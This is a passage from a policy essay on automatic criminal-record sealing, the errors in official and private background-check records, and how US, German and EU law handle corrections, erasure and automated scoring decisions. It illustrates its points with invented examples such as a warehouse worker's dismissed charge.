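The researchers could not see how many charges the courts had sealed correctly in those counties, so the 200,000 figure is not an error rate either. But it shows that an outside team with a fairly simple program can find failures that the state has left in place for years.

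### Automatic and automated

Chen and colleagues found that automatic relief, meaning relief that needs no application, is still far from automated. They have been interviewing officials, advocates and people with eligible records since 2021, in a study of nine states. Roberts, Lissy and colleagues (2023) use the two words differently in *Technical and Operational Challenges of Implementing Clean Slate*, a study of 11 states, calling the process "not automatic per se, but rather automated at least to some degree". Both groups describe a process that the state starts itself but that takes a lot of manual work to finish.

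The clearest example is Utah, where courts identify eligible cases, prosecutors review the list, and a judge signs the orders. The courts then send the orders to the state's Bureau of Criminal Identification, where software tries to match each one to a case, an incident and a person in the police database. One official estimated in an interview with Chen and colleagues that the software matches "only about 14, maybe 15%" of orders. For the rest, staff have to find the person and the incident by hand, check both the state's record and the FBI's, clear the entry, and notify the local police, who may have no software for their part of the work.

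A low matching rate can quickly produce a backlog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts send 1,000 orders a week and software matches 150, leaving 850 for staff. If staff can finish 600, the backlog grows by 250 a week, or 13,000 a year. Raising the number of automatic matches to 400 would stop the growth without hiring anybody. Hiring would be slow to help, as the Utah bureau told the researchers that new staff need at least six months of training.

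All of Utah's courts use one computer system, an advantage that other states envied. A local official there recalled hearing that Pennsylvania had to build its process three times, for three court systems. But Utah had difficulty when the police had to match the courts' orders to their own files. A benefits agency that wanted to withdraw Pettifer's fraud flag from the housing agency's files would face the same problem if the two agencies numbered their cases differently.

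### Why software cannot find the records

Nearly all state criminal histories are electronic (97.2 percent in 2018, according to Roberts and colleagues), but many are incomplete. A criminal history begins when the police report an arrest, and a prosecutor or court has to report the outcome later. According to Chien, about 32 percent of arrests in state systems have no recorded outcome. Without one, a program cannot tell a dismissed charge, which the law seals, from a conviction, which it might not.

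Greiner and colleagues found the same gap in Pennsylvania's court data. More than 100,000 charges in the four counties had no recorded outcome even though the case was closed. Almost all dated from before 2007, when the last counties moved their files to the statewide system. Tens of thousands of other charges in Allegheny County had the outcome "Migrated Disposition", which means that the file was moved but doesn't show how the case ended. The courts seem to have decided that they had no authority to seal such cases. The move explains only part of the problem, because the researchers also found recent charges that were plainly marked as dismissed or withdrawn but were still visible.

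Inconsistent spelling also causes failures. In the background checks, Chien found dismissals entered as "Dismisse", "dismissed — loe" and "DISMISSED — YOP/YES". A program that looks for the exact word "dismissed" will miss "Dismisse", and one that accepts similar spellings may also match entries that aren't dismissals.

Someone can often fill in a missing outcome, but only by going back to the source record. A Pennsylvania courts administrator told Chen and colleagues that some counties had done this by looking up the old paper files. In other states, the technology is also an obstacle. A Connecticut corrections official described searching nationwide for programmers who understood the department's system and bringing some back from retirement, and a California county official was still receiving faxes.

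The law's eligibility conditions can make automatic sealing harder, because each one requires data that a different agency may hold. Courts hold case outcomes, prisons hold release dates, and another office may track unpaid fines. The Clean Slate Initiative's 2022 profile of Oklahoma describes a law that requires a check for pending charges in other states, which the state might be unable to automate. Oklahoma's investigation bureau expected to research most cases manually. Under Pennsylvania's original law, any unpaid court debt blocked sealing. The Philadelphia district attorney's office found that this excluded half of the misdemeanour convictions across the state that would otherwise have qualified, and in 2020 lawmakers dropped the condition for fines and fees.

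Simpler conditions for sealing would let more people qualify and let software decide more cases. Code for America, a non-profit that has helped more than 20 states with such laws, similarly argues in *The Advocates Guide to Automatic Record Sealing* (2025) that a sealing policy is worth having only if agencies can carry it out. States could simplify the conditions by starting the waiting period on the date of the court's decision, which the court already has, instead of the date the sentence ended. Hustedt, Bechtel and Lattimore (2025) recommend this in *Understanding the Intent and Impact of State-Initiated Record Clearing Policies*, as summarised in the Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Intent and Impact of Clean Slate Policies*.

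South Carolina had the best result in Chien's audit. The local court that dismissed a minor case there can expunge it directly, without waiting for a higher judge, whereas in Pennsylvania a central office draws up the list and other agencies act on it. Chien also found South Carolina's entries more uniform than those of the other four states. She offers this only as a possible explanation, but it makes sense that a court closing a case would have better information about the outcome than a program could find 20 years later.

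### Backlogs and late starts

Several states have passed laws that they could not carry out on time. Utah passed its law in 2019, and by 2024 the backlog was so large that the legislature paused new automatic clearances to let agencies catch up. Connecticut passed its law in 2021. By March 2024, Chien notes, about 13,600 residents had benefited, compared with an expected 80,000, and people with more serious records were more likely to still be waiting. According to reports, outdated technology and unresolved legal questions caused the delays. The state hired a contractor that October to speed up the process.

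Delaware, whose population is less than a tenth of Pennsylvania's, expected to spend over $6 million on automatic record clearing in the three years to 2024. Two-thirds of that was for running costs, mainly the salaries of 16 new staff. By 2022, according to the Clean Slate Initiative, agencies were struggling to access the money and fill the posts. Delaware's first automated batch, announced in June 2026, cleared 64,000 cases.

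Michigan did much better. Its legislature allowed two years for preparation, twice as long as Pennsylvania's, and automatic clearing began on schedule in April 2023. By March 2024 the state had fully cleared the records of about 283,000 people and partly cleared those of another 912,000. In 2010, petitions had produced just over 2,000 expungements. A Michigan advocate told Chen and colleagues that the state met its deadline because officials in the governor's office, the police and the courts all wanted automatic clearing to happen. That may be true, but other states could more easily copy the extra year of preparation. Pennsylvania's police, who had to work through 50 years of old cases in one year, suggested that other states allow two or three years.

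If the damage to a person's working life comes early, a backlog of several years could use up much of whatever benefit sealing has.

### Nobody tells the person

Pennsylvania does not notify people when it seals their records automatically, whereas a successful petitioner gets a court order. A survey of 800 people with arrest or conviction records in Pennsylvania, Utah and Michigan, which Chien cites, found that between 54 and 71 percent had not heard of their state's law. Someone who knows about the law can search the Pennsylvania courts' website for free, but finding no case could mean either that it was sealed or that the name was misspelt. A copy of the police record costs $20 and can take three months or longer to arrive.

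States have a reason not to notify people when they seal a record. Officials in Delaware pointed out that a letter to someone's last known address might reach the wrong person and disclose the record the state was trying to hide. They considered a hotline or a website with identity checks. Colorado runs a website where people can look up whether the state has sealed their case, if they provide the court, year, case number and proof of identity. In Minnesota, a judge who dismisses a case must tell the defendant at the hearing that the record may later qualify for automatic expungement. This takes little effort because the defendant is already in the room, but it doesn't reach people whose cases ended years ago, and it can't confirm that the record was sealed.

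Notifying people made no difference to their employment in San Joaquin County, but it matters for finding errors. If three in ten eligible charges stay visible and over half of the people affected have never heard of the law, most of the people the state has missed do not know they have anything to complain about.

People who do find an error also have little remedy. Chien argues that lawsuits are poorly suited to these errors, because state agencies often have immunity and winning one case does not repair the program that caused thousands of others. Minnesota's law, for instance, shields employees of its criminal records bureau from civil liability for how they carry out automatic expungement. Chien recommends regular government audits, a simple procedure for complaints and corrections, and free access to one's own record. She also wants states to publish their criteria in machine-readable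 form, and knows of no state website that discloses enough for an outsider to reproduce the decisions. The audits seem the most valuable of these measures, since they do not depend on people noticing errors in records they cannot see.

### Records sealed by mistake

In every error measured so far, the state left a record visible that it should have sealed. The opposite error, sealing a record that the law keeps public, is much harder to study. Chien says that her method could not detect it, and neither could the four-county search, because both looked only at records that were still visible. Documented cases are hard to find, but that is weak evidence that they are rare, since the person who benefits has no reason to report the mistake and nobody else can see it.

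Pennsylvania's process gives some protection against sealing records by mistake. The police compare the misdemeanours on each list with their own files and object to those that do not qualify, and the courts do not seal cases with doubtful outcomes. But the police have approved in advance the two categories that make up more than 99 percent of sealed records. If a clerk entered "dismissed" for a case that ended in a conviction, the program would probably seal it without anybody checking.

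Sealing a record by mistake would usually do limited harm, because police and prosecutors can still see it. Employers and landlords, however, could not. An auditor could estimate how often such mistakes happen by comparing a random sample of sealed cases with the court files, but the auditor would have to be the state or someone it authorises.

Leaving unclear cases visible protects the public's access to convictions, but a person whose case was dismissed in 1998 may keep a record because someone lost the outcome while moving files. About a third of arrests in state systems have no recorded outcome, so this policy affects many people. A state could instead hide old arrests unless a prosecutor can show that they ended in a conviction.

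### The case against sealing

One objection to automatic sealing is that it may hurt people who have never had a record. Employers who cannot check for a record may guess from other traits, including race. Greiner and colleagues point to research on "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Credible studies found that these laws reduced job opportunities for some groups, particularly young Black men. Automatic sealing looks similar, since it also takes information away from employers.

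Sealing hides less from employers than ban-the-box laws do, though. Suppose that 30 of 100 young men in some group have a record, and that ten of those records are old enough to seal. Under a ban-the-box law, an employer choosing whom to interview can't see who has a record and may assume a 30 percent chance for each man. Under a sealing law, a background check still reveals 20 of the records. Of the 80 men whose checks are clean, ten (12.5 percent) have a hidden record, and those records are old, so an employer has less to gain by guessing who has one.

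This is a reason to expect a smaller effect, but it does not prove there is none. Testing for an effect would mean following young Black men without records before and after a Clean Slate law. The tax-data research in Pennsylvania followed people who had records, so it cannot show whether this effect exists.

Supporters also reply that sealing reduces racial differences in who has a record. Chien and co-authors analyzed a random quarter of Illinois criminal histories and found that clearing every eligible record would shrink the gap between Black and white residents by 31 percent for convictions generally and 57 percent for felonies. These projections assume perfect implementation and concern records, not hiring. An analysis of California's law seems at first to show the opposite, because Black Californians were over-represented among those who could not get a fully clean record.

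Both findings can be right. Suppose 40 of 100 Black residents and 10 of 100 white residents have a record. If the law clears 20 percent of the Black residents' records and 30 percent of the white residents', the numbers fall to 32 and 7. The gap narrows from 30 people to 25, even though a Black resident with a record was less likely to have it cleared. Poor data could widen that difference in clearance rates. Chien cites research showing that states where Black people make up a larger share of those with felony records tend to have less complete and accurate files.

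Another objection is that sealing records could make it harder to hold the justice system to account. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Clean Slate Laws Would Erase Criminal Records* reports that journalists, defence lawyers and civil society groups disagree about what the effect will be. Charges that ended without a conviction are the easiest records to justify hiding, but they could also reveal a police officer who repeatedly makes baseless arrests.

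Keeping records but restricting access to them partly meets this objection. Pennsylvania keeps the records it seals. Its rules in 2022 gave researchers no access, but the state could allow it, as Michigan did for Prescott and Starr. Destroying records makes such access impossible. South Carolina, which left the fewest hidden charges visible in Chien's audit, requires agencies to destroy arrest and booking records, mug shots and fingerprints when a case ends without a conviction, with some exceptions for police.

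## Background checks and credit files: copies that outlive the original

Sealing removes a case from the government's public files, but most employers and landlords get criminal records from private companies that keep their own files. According to figures Chien cites, about 90 percent of American companies and most landlords use criminal background checks. Sealing helps an applicant only if the background check company also updates its copy.

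### One dismissed charge and its copies

Police in Pittsburgh charge Walter Kubiak, an invented warehouse worker, with theft, and in March a judge dismisses the case.

1. Early in April a data broker, a company that collects records and resells them, downloads a month of court cases in bulk, including his.
2. The broker sells a copy of the file to a tenant-screening company.
3. In May the state seals the charge, and the courts take it off their website.
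4. In September Kubiak applies for a flat. The landlord's software orders a report from the screening company, which still has the April copy. The company's program combines the theft charge with his income and rental history into a score of 54 out of 100, and the landlord accepts only applicants who score 60 or more.

The sealing order binds the courts and the police, but companies also hold copies of the record. A company that only adds new cases each month will not notice that an old one has been removed unless it compares its whole file with the court's or obtains a list of cases to delete. Pennsylvania gives such a list to companies that buy its data in bulk, but the screening company bought from the broker, so it depends on the broker to forward the list. Someone must then recalculate Kubiak's score.

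If each holder of a record passes a deletion on to the next with probability *p*, the deletion reaches the end of a chain of *k* handovers with probability *p*ᵏ. If *p* is 0.9 and there are three handovers (court to broker, broker to screening company, screening company to landlord's software), that probability is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If four brokers bought the case record and each supplied a separate chain, the chance that every copy disappears is about 28 percent. The 90 percent is an invented figure, but long chains would lose many deletions even if every company were fairly careful.

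The last handover is increasingly from one program to another. Gusto and Workday, which sell hiring software, have built connections to background-check companies such as Checkr and First Advantage. Chien notes that it is unclear how a criminal record is used after that. It might rule an applicant out or count as one item in an overall score. Tenant-screening reports that she cites show a rating and the criminal record together without explaining how the record affects the rating. Kubiak could see his score of 54 and still not know whether the charge had lowered it by two points or twenty. None of this requires machine learning, since a fixed table of points would produce the same score.

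### Comparing official and private records

Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The Problem with Criminal Records*, measured how often private files are wrong. They obtained official state records, which are tied to fingerprints, for 101 people in New Jersey who had each faced at least one criminal charge, though not all had been convicted. They then ordered a background check on each person from a federally regulated company and looked up the same people through an unregulated "people search" provider. They also interviewed participants.

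On the regulated checks, 60 percent of participants had at least one false entry, meaning a charge that was not theirs or that misstated their record. On the unregulated checks, 50 percent did. For about 90 percent of participants, the checks left out at least one charge that was in their official record.

If the 101 people are treated as a random sample, the margin of error on the 60 percent figure is about ten points either way. The regulated checks may therefore be no worse than the unregulated ones, but the study gives no evidence that regulation made them better. The figures give the share of people with at least one error, not the share of entries that are wrong. A person with 20 correct charges and one false one counts the same as a person whose whole report is about someone else.

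The 60 percent measures something different from the figure in Chien's audit, in which 2 percent of checks showed a charge that the law should have hidden. Chien's checks covered job applicants in general, many of whom had no record, and she looked only for that kind of error. Because the checks were anonymous, she could not have spotted a charge that belonged to someone else.

Stewart thinks mistaken identity is a large part of the problem. In *Study shows background checks don't always check out* (Ours, 2024), a news release from the University of Maryland, he explains that private companies link records by name, alias and birth date, whereas the police use fingerprints. One participant, who had two drug convictions from decades earlier, had once used an alias similar to that of a man with a long record. The companies attached that man's charges, including attempted murder, to the participant.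 Stewart believes this helps explain why the participant always had trouble finding a decent job.

A name and birth date do not always identify one person. Suppose a large state has 2,000 men called James Brown, with birth dates spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,250 days. They form 1,999,000 possible pairs, and about 110 of those pairs will share a birth date. A matching program that also tolerates a misspelt name or two swapped digits will confuse more people. A stricter program will confuse fewer but miss more genuine records, which is one way a file can contain both false entries and gaps.

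The official record isn't a perfect standard either, because many of the arrests in it have no recorded outcome. A company could correctly report a dismissal that the state never entered. The researchers partly guarded against this by checking the results with the participants, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is the main American law on companies that produce credit reports and background checks. Its accuracy rule requires a company to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". The rule governs the company's methods, so an error does not by itself break the law.

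Chien describes how courts have applied the rule to cleared records. In 2019 a federal court in Connecticut treated a report as inaccurate because it included a conviction that the state had erased. But in 1989 a federal court in New York found that a company had acted responsibly when it reported a record that a court had vacated, because that court's docket still showed it. Chien therefore doubts that a company breaks the Act by reporting a charge that a state was legally required to seal but left visible. People whose records Pennsylvania failed to seal may have no claim against anyone.

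The Act also lets people see what a company has reported. Before rejecting an applicant because of a report, an employer must send them a copy of it and a summary of their rights. Other users must tell the person when a report has led to an unfavourable decision, including the refusal of a government licence or benefit, and name the company that supplied the report.

Anyone who finds an error can dispute it with the company, which then has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if the person sends further information during that time. The company must correct or delete any entry it finds wrong or cannot verify. It has no duty to reinvestigate until someone complains.

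A company can follow the seven-year limit on reporting charges without a conviction by checking the date on its own copy, with no need for a complaint or a message from the court. This probably helps explain why Agan and colleagues found no breach of the limit, whereas sealed charges do turn up in reports. An agency could do the same with a fraud flag by storing an expiry date with every copy, so that each office could drop the flag without hearing from the others.

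Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions. A background check company may report a shoplifting conviction from 1990 unless a court has cleared it or a state law forbids reporting it. States can do little to add limits, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act overrides state reporting periods that differ from its own, except those already in force on 30 September 1996.

The Act does not cover "people search" sites or websites that publish police mugshots, and some firms that sell reports disclaim its duties or deny that it applies to them. A landlord who types Kubiak's name into such a site can find the charge and refuse him without giving any of the notices, leaving Kubiak with nothing to dispute and no way of knowing what went wrong.

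### Waiting for the person to notice

The dispute process requires people to apply, and they drop out at the same steps as in Michigan's expungement process. An advantage over expungement is that job applicants get a notice, with the evidence, when the error is about to harm them. Few people with an old conviction get a letter saying they can now clear it.

The steps after the complaint are weaker. Thirty days is a long time for an employer to keep a vacancy open, so the job can be gone by the time an applicant wins the dispute. The correction also covers only one company's file. Other companies that bought the same record have no reason to check theirs, and the applicant may not know who they are. Lageson thinks people facing these errors have little legal recourse.

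Disputes work better for some errors than for others. Kubiak knows at once that an attempted murder charge isn't his, but neither the courts nor an auditor working from anonymous data could tell. A complaint from the person may be the only practical way to find a case of mistaken identity. With sealed charges, the state knows exactly which cases it has sealed and when, while the person may never have heard of the law, so leaving people to find these errors wastes information the state already has.

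### Chien's proposals for background-check companies

Chien argues that companies should remove sealed records without waiting for a complaint. Several states already require part of this. Indiana and Texas forbid companies to pass on a record once they know that a court has expunged it, and Colorado and Connecticut require them to delete it.

Deletion works only if the company learns of the change, so Chien also wants to require companies to refresh data before reporting them. Connecticut requires buyers of its criminal records to purchase updates, monthly or on another official schedule, and to permanently delete whatever the state has erased. With monthly updates, a sealed case stays in the copy for about two weeks on average, if sealing dates are spread evenly through the month. With yearly updates, the average would be about six months, which could cover a whole search for work or housing.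 Virginia requires reports to show when the company collected the data, so that readers can at least see how old they are.

These rules work only if companies obey them, and Chien reports that companies treat lawsuits as a cost of doing business. She prefers to make deletion a condition of access. Pennsylvania does this in its contract for bulk court data, which requires buyers to collect updates every week and to make anyone they supply delete expunged cases too. A company can keep operating after a fine, but if it loses access it has no new court records to sell. Unlike the sealing order, the contract also tries to reach the screening company at the end of Kubiak's chain.

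This seems the most promising of her proposals, but it would miss companies that copy cases from the courts' public website, because those companies sign no bulk contract. Greiner and colleagues copied cases this way for their research. A contract also doesn't help with charges that Pennsylvania failed to seal.

A more ambitious proposal would have companies apply the state's sealing rules themselves each time they prepare a report, much as they already filter out charges older than seven years. This would catch records that the state had missed. Chien acknowledges that the federal Act may override such a state rule, at least for charges without a conviction, because it already sets a reporting period for them. Companies would also need exact instructions on which records qualify and what to do when a date or outcome is missing. Companies prefer to report too much because a customer who later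 discovers an omitted conviction will complain, while the people named in the reports would prefer them to leave doubtful entries out.

Chien also wants each report to explain which sealing laws apply and how people can check their own records, and wants companies to notify a public clearinghouse of apparent government errors. The second duty could be especially useful, because a company that handles reports from many states can notice patterns of mistakes that no single applicant could.

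Stewart suggests going further and having the state or the FBI run the checks, using fingerprints. There would then be fewer copies to correct, and fewer people would have a stranger's charges on their files. He accepts that these checks may take longer. Government records also lack some case outcomes, so the checks would still contain substantial errors, though fewer than now.

### Germany: how long a credit agency may keep a copy

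A German dispute over insolvency records raised the question of whether a private copy may outlast a public original. A court can release an insolvent person from the debts they could not pay. The state publishes this discharge online and removes it after six months. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, copied discharges from the public register and kept them for three years. That period came from the credit agencies' own code of conduct, which the data protection authority had approved.

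Two people, whom the court papers call UF and AB, received discharges in December 2020 and March 2021 and asked SCHUFA to delete its entries. SCHUFA refused, and Hesse's data protection commissioner found that SCHUFA had acted lawfully. UF and AB sued the commissioner in an administrative court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) as joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22.

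The Court ruled in December 2023 that a credit agency may not keep a discharge after the public register has deleted it. SCHUFA relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest, unless the person's own interests outweigh that interest. The Court accepted that lenders have a legitimate interest in knowing whom they lend to, and EU law requires them to check. But agencies count a discharge against the person, which can make it harder to meet basic needs, and the harm grows the longer they keep the record.

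By limiting publication of a discharge to six months, German lawmakers had judged that the person's interests outweigh the public's interest in the information after that period. A discharge is meant to let someone return to economic life, and the Court reasoned that letting agencies go on using private copies would defeat that purpose. Once the six months ended, SCHUFA had to delete the data as soon as possible. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold a parallel copy during the six months.

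The approved code of conduct could not justify the three-year period, because an industry code cannot allow what the GDPR forbids. The Court also held that national courts must be able to review a regulator's decision in full, which mattered because the commissioner had sided with SCHUFA. In a separate ruling that day, described in its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the Court treated SCHUFA's credit scores as automated decisions when lenders rely heavily on them.

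Unlike a successful dispute under the American Act, the ruling sets a rule for everyone in the same position. But it came almost three years after UF's discharge, when the three-year period in the code had nearly run out.

### Settled debts

German courts then had to decide whether the same reasoning covers ordinary debts paid late. Germany keeps a public register of debtors too, and it deletes an entry after payment. In April 2025 the higher regional court in Cologne concluded that SCHUFA must likewise delete a default as soon as the debtor has paid. The claimant had paid three debts up to 21 months late, and SCHUFA was still telling companies that the risk of default was "very critical". The court awarded the claimant €500.

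One day later the higher regional court in Munich ruled the other way, allowing SCHUFA to keep a settled default on file for three years, at least where the debt was several thousand euros and had gone unpaid for years (*Zulässigkeit der dreijährigen Speicherung von Daten über erledigte Zahlungsstörungen*, OLG München, 2025). In a later case, OLG München (2025) held that, three years after payment, a settled default still significantly raises the risk of another one.

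The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, overturned the Cologne ruling on 18 December 2025. As heise online's *Credit data storage* explains, it distinguished between sources. SCHUFA had copied the insolvency discharges from a public register, but creditors had reported these defaults to it directly. SCHUFA's entry was therefore not a copy that could undermine the register's deletion date. The court approved, as a generally fair balance, the periods in a revised code of conduct that took effect in January 2025:

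| Type of entry | How long an agency may keep it |
|---|---|
| Insolvency discharge copied from the public register | No longer than the register, which deletes it after six months |
| Settled debt reported by a creditor | Up to three years after payment |
| Settled debt paid within 100 days of the report, with no other defaults or register entries | 18 months after payment |
| Settled debt where the person shows special circumstances | Possibly less |

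The Federal Court sent the case back to Cologne to consider whether the claimant had special circumstances. Other courts have interpreted these narrowly. In *Speicherfristen für erledigte Zahlungsstörungen bei Wirtschaftsauskunfteien* (OLG Nürnberg, 2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg found that trouble opening a bank account, renting a flat or changing energy supplier was not enough, because people with an entry normally face such trouble. It suggested that a case might qualify if the person had fallen behind only because someone else unexpectedly failed to pay them, and had quickly put it right. In *Löschung der Eintragung eines Schuldners im Verzeichnis einer Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (OLG München, 2026), the Munich court took the same view of a man who could not get a car loan. According to *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026), a briefing by Freshfields,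 a law firm that advises businesses, appeal courts in Koblenz and Frankfurt also intend to follow the Federal Court.

A fixed period already takes account of the ordinary harm that an entry causes, so people can rarely shorten it by proving that harm. The man in Munich received his insolvency discharge in April 2022, so under the European ruling an agency could keep the discharge only until about October of that year. He paid an old debt in September 2023, and SCHUFA may keep that entry until September 2026, although a lender may draw much the same conclusion about him from either entry.

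SCHUFA argues that without such data there would be fewer loans and higher interest rates. The Munich court's view that old defaults predict new ones supports this argument, but predictive value cannot be the only test. An insolvency discharge may well predict future trouble too, but the European Court still ordered its deletion because lawmakers had decided when it should stop counting. No legislature has set a date for settled debts reported by creditors, and the industry's code sets one instead.

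The distinction between sources would also matter for copies held by public agencies. If the housing agency copied Pettifer's fraud flag from the benefits agency, the European reasoning suggests that it should delete the copy when the original is deleted. But if a housing officer separately recorded her rent arrears, that entry is a new source record with its own retention period, even though the false flag caused the arrears.

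The Nuremberg court noted that a settled default stops affecting a person's SCHUFA score once SCHUFA deletes the entry. But a bank that obtained the old score a month earlier still has it on file.

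## The European Union: rights to rectification, erasure and human review

The European ruling against SCHUFA's three-year copies was based on the GDPR, which also binds public agencies. The GDPR gives people rights against every "controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. If Pettifer lived in an EU country, she could use these rights against the benefits agency, the housing agency and the border agency. Most of the rights would take effect only if she made a request.

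### What each article requires

| GDPR article | What the controller must do | Who has to act first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (storage limitation) | Keep data that identify people no longer than the purpose requires | The controller |
| 16 (rectification) | Correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data | The person |
| 17 (erasure) | Delete data if one of six grounds applies and no exception does | Usually the person |
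| 19 (notification) | Tell every recipient about a correction or deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The controller, once it has corrected or deleted something |
| 22 (automated decisions) | Outside three exceptions, not leave important decisions about people to software alone | The controller, though human review usually needs a request |

Pettifer would start with Article 16 by sending the benefits agency proof that she cancelled the flight. The agency must answer within a month, or three if the request is complex. Under Article 18 she can also insist that the agency stop using the disputed entry while it checks. If it accepts her proof, it must correct the flag and, under Article 19, tell the housing agency.

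Article 19 requires a controller to pass on corrections, but only to recipients of the data. A correction by the benefits agency is not sent to the border agency, which supplied the false entry, so Pettifer has to write to the border agency separately. Article 19 also does not require the housing agency to recalculate her risk score or reconsider a decision. The housing agency has its own duty to keep its data accurate, but somebody there has to act on the notice of the correction.

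The score is harder to correct than the travel entry, because even a sound model gives some innocent people high scores. Correcting the data does not restore her allowance either, so she also needs to appeal under benefits law.

### Why agencies can refuse to erase

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, sets out the conditions for erasure in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person can demand it on any of six grounds:

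- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground for using the data.
- The person successfully objects to the use of the data, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller has processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires the controller to delete the data.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

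The controller can still refuse to erase data it needs for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information; a legal duty or an official task; public health; archiving, research or statistics; and legal claims.

The exception for official tasks shields many administrative records from erasure on request. Agencies usually collect data because a statute requires it, so claimants have no consent to withdraw. An agency can refuse to delete a file as long as it needs the file for its task. This is reasonable because agencies have to answer to auditors and respond to appeals, and a claimant who could erase her payment history could also erase the evidence of an overpayment.

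But the exception covers only data that the agency still needs. Once the retention period for a fraud flag has ended, an agency would struggle to argue that its task requires the flag. The exception also does not apply to rectification. Pettifer can therefore demand correction of a false entry at any time, but usually has to wait for an accurate one to expire.

More than a dozen authorities reported difficulties with the exceptions to the right to erasure, and some controllers treated an exception as automatic without looking at the individual case. Controllers tended to refuse either hardly any requests or more than half. The authorities that carried out enforcement actions nevertheless found most refusals justified, which suggests that many people ask for erasure when the law does not entitle them to it.

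### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 concerns decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, so a person does not have to invoke it. The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Public agencies more often rely on a law that authorises automation. The GDPR requires such a law to contain suitable safeguards but lets lawmakers choose them, so whether a benefit claimant can insist on human review depends largely on national law.

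A controller could try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign the decision. The Court of Justice limited this in its December 2023 SCHUFA scoring ruling (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after SCHUFA gave OQ a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each item as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

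The Court saw that this argument would leave people without protection. SCHUFA claimed that only the lender had made a decision, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

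The case concerned private contracts, but the reasoning seems to fit an agency that receives a score from another office, because Article 22 does not distinguish between public and private controllers. The Court set no threshold for how strongly officials must rely on the score, and their reliance is hard to prove. Suppose caseworkers refuse 970 of every 1,000 applicants whom the software marks as high risk. They may be following the software, or the software may be accurate and they would refuse the same applicants without it. An agency could test this by hiding the score in a sample of the files. If caseworkers then refused only 600 of every 1,000, the score would be deciding many of the cases.

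### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right that applies even when software doesn't decide alone. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, if the decision significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them.

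Article 86 could help in the common case where software informs an official's decision, but it gives people only a right to an explanation, with no right to have the decision changed. EU or national law can also make exceptions to it. The Act covers only AI systems, which exclude software that merely carries out rules written by people. Plain data matching like HMRC's would therefore probably fall outside Article 86, though a decision based solely on it could still fall under Article 22.

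Article 86 will also become useful later than planned. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the National Law Review, a legal news site, the amendment postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts, so the right has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed parts include the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so an agency that receives a request before December 2027 may well reply that it does not yet have a high-risk system. A court might reject that reply because the right itself is in force, but claimants cannot count on it.

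Article 22 has not changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The draft would have let a company automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would have changed less for public agencies, which could already automate decisions if a law authorised them to.

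Member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, appear to have resisted the redesign of Article 22. An early compromise text seemed to drop it, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, lists changes on sensitive data and AI training but none to Article 22. The Commission's version could still return, because the European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position. It expects to do so in February 2027, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that.

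### Who asks for erasure

In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how controllers handle erasure. According to the EDPB, nine of them opened or continued formal investigations and 23 gathered facts. They received answers from 764 controllers. Of these, 431 were public bodies, about half of them local authorities.

Most of the 764 controllers had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, and about 70 percent received fewer than ten a year. Yet authorities had often chosen them because they held sensitive data or large amounts of data, and 19 authorities included controllers with data on more than a million people.

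Customers were more willing to make requests than citizens dealing with public services, applicants for those services, employees and job applicants. A plausible reason is that customers can take their business elsewhere, while claimants depend on the agency and may not want to annoy it. Claimants may also assume, often correctly, that the agency can refuse. But seven authorities found that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made a disproportionate number of requests, so dependence does not always stop people from asking.

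The survey did not count the people entitled to erasure, so its figures cannot be used to calculate an uptake gap like the one in Michigan, and the low number of requests does not prove that many people are missing out. The authorities' findings on retention periods make it unlikely that requests are low because agencies delete their records on time. Thirteen authorities also found that some controllers told people too little about the right to erasure.

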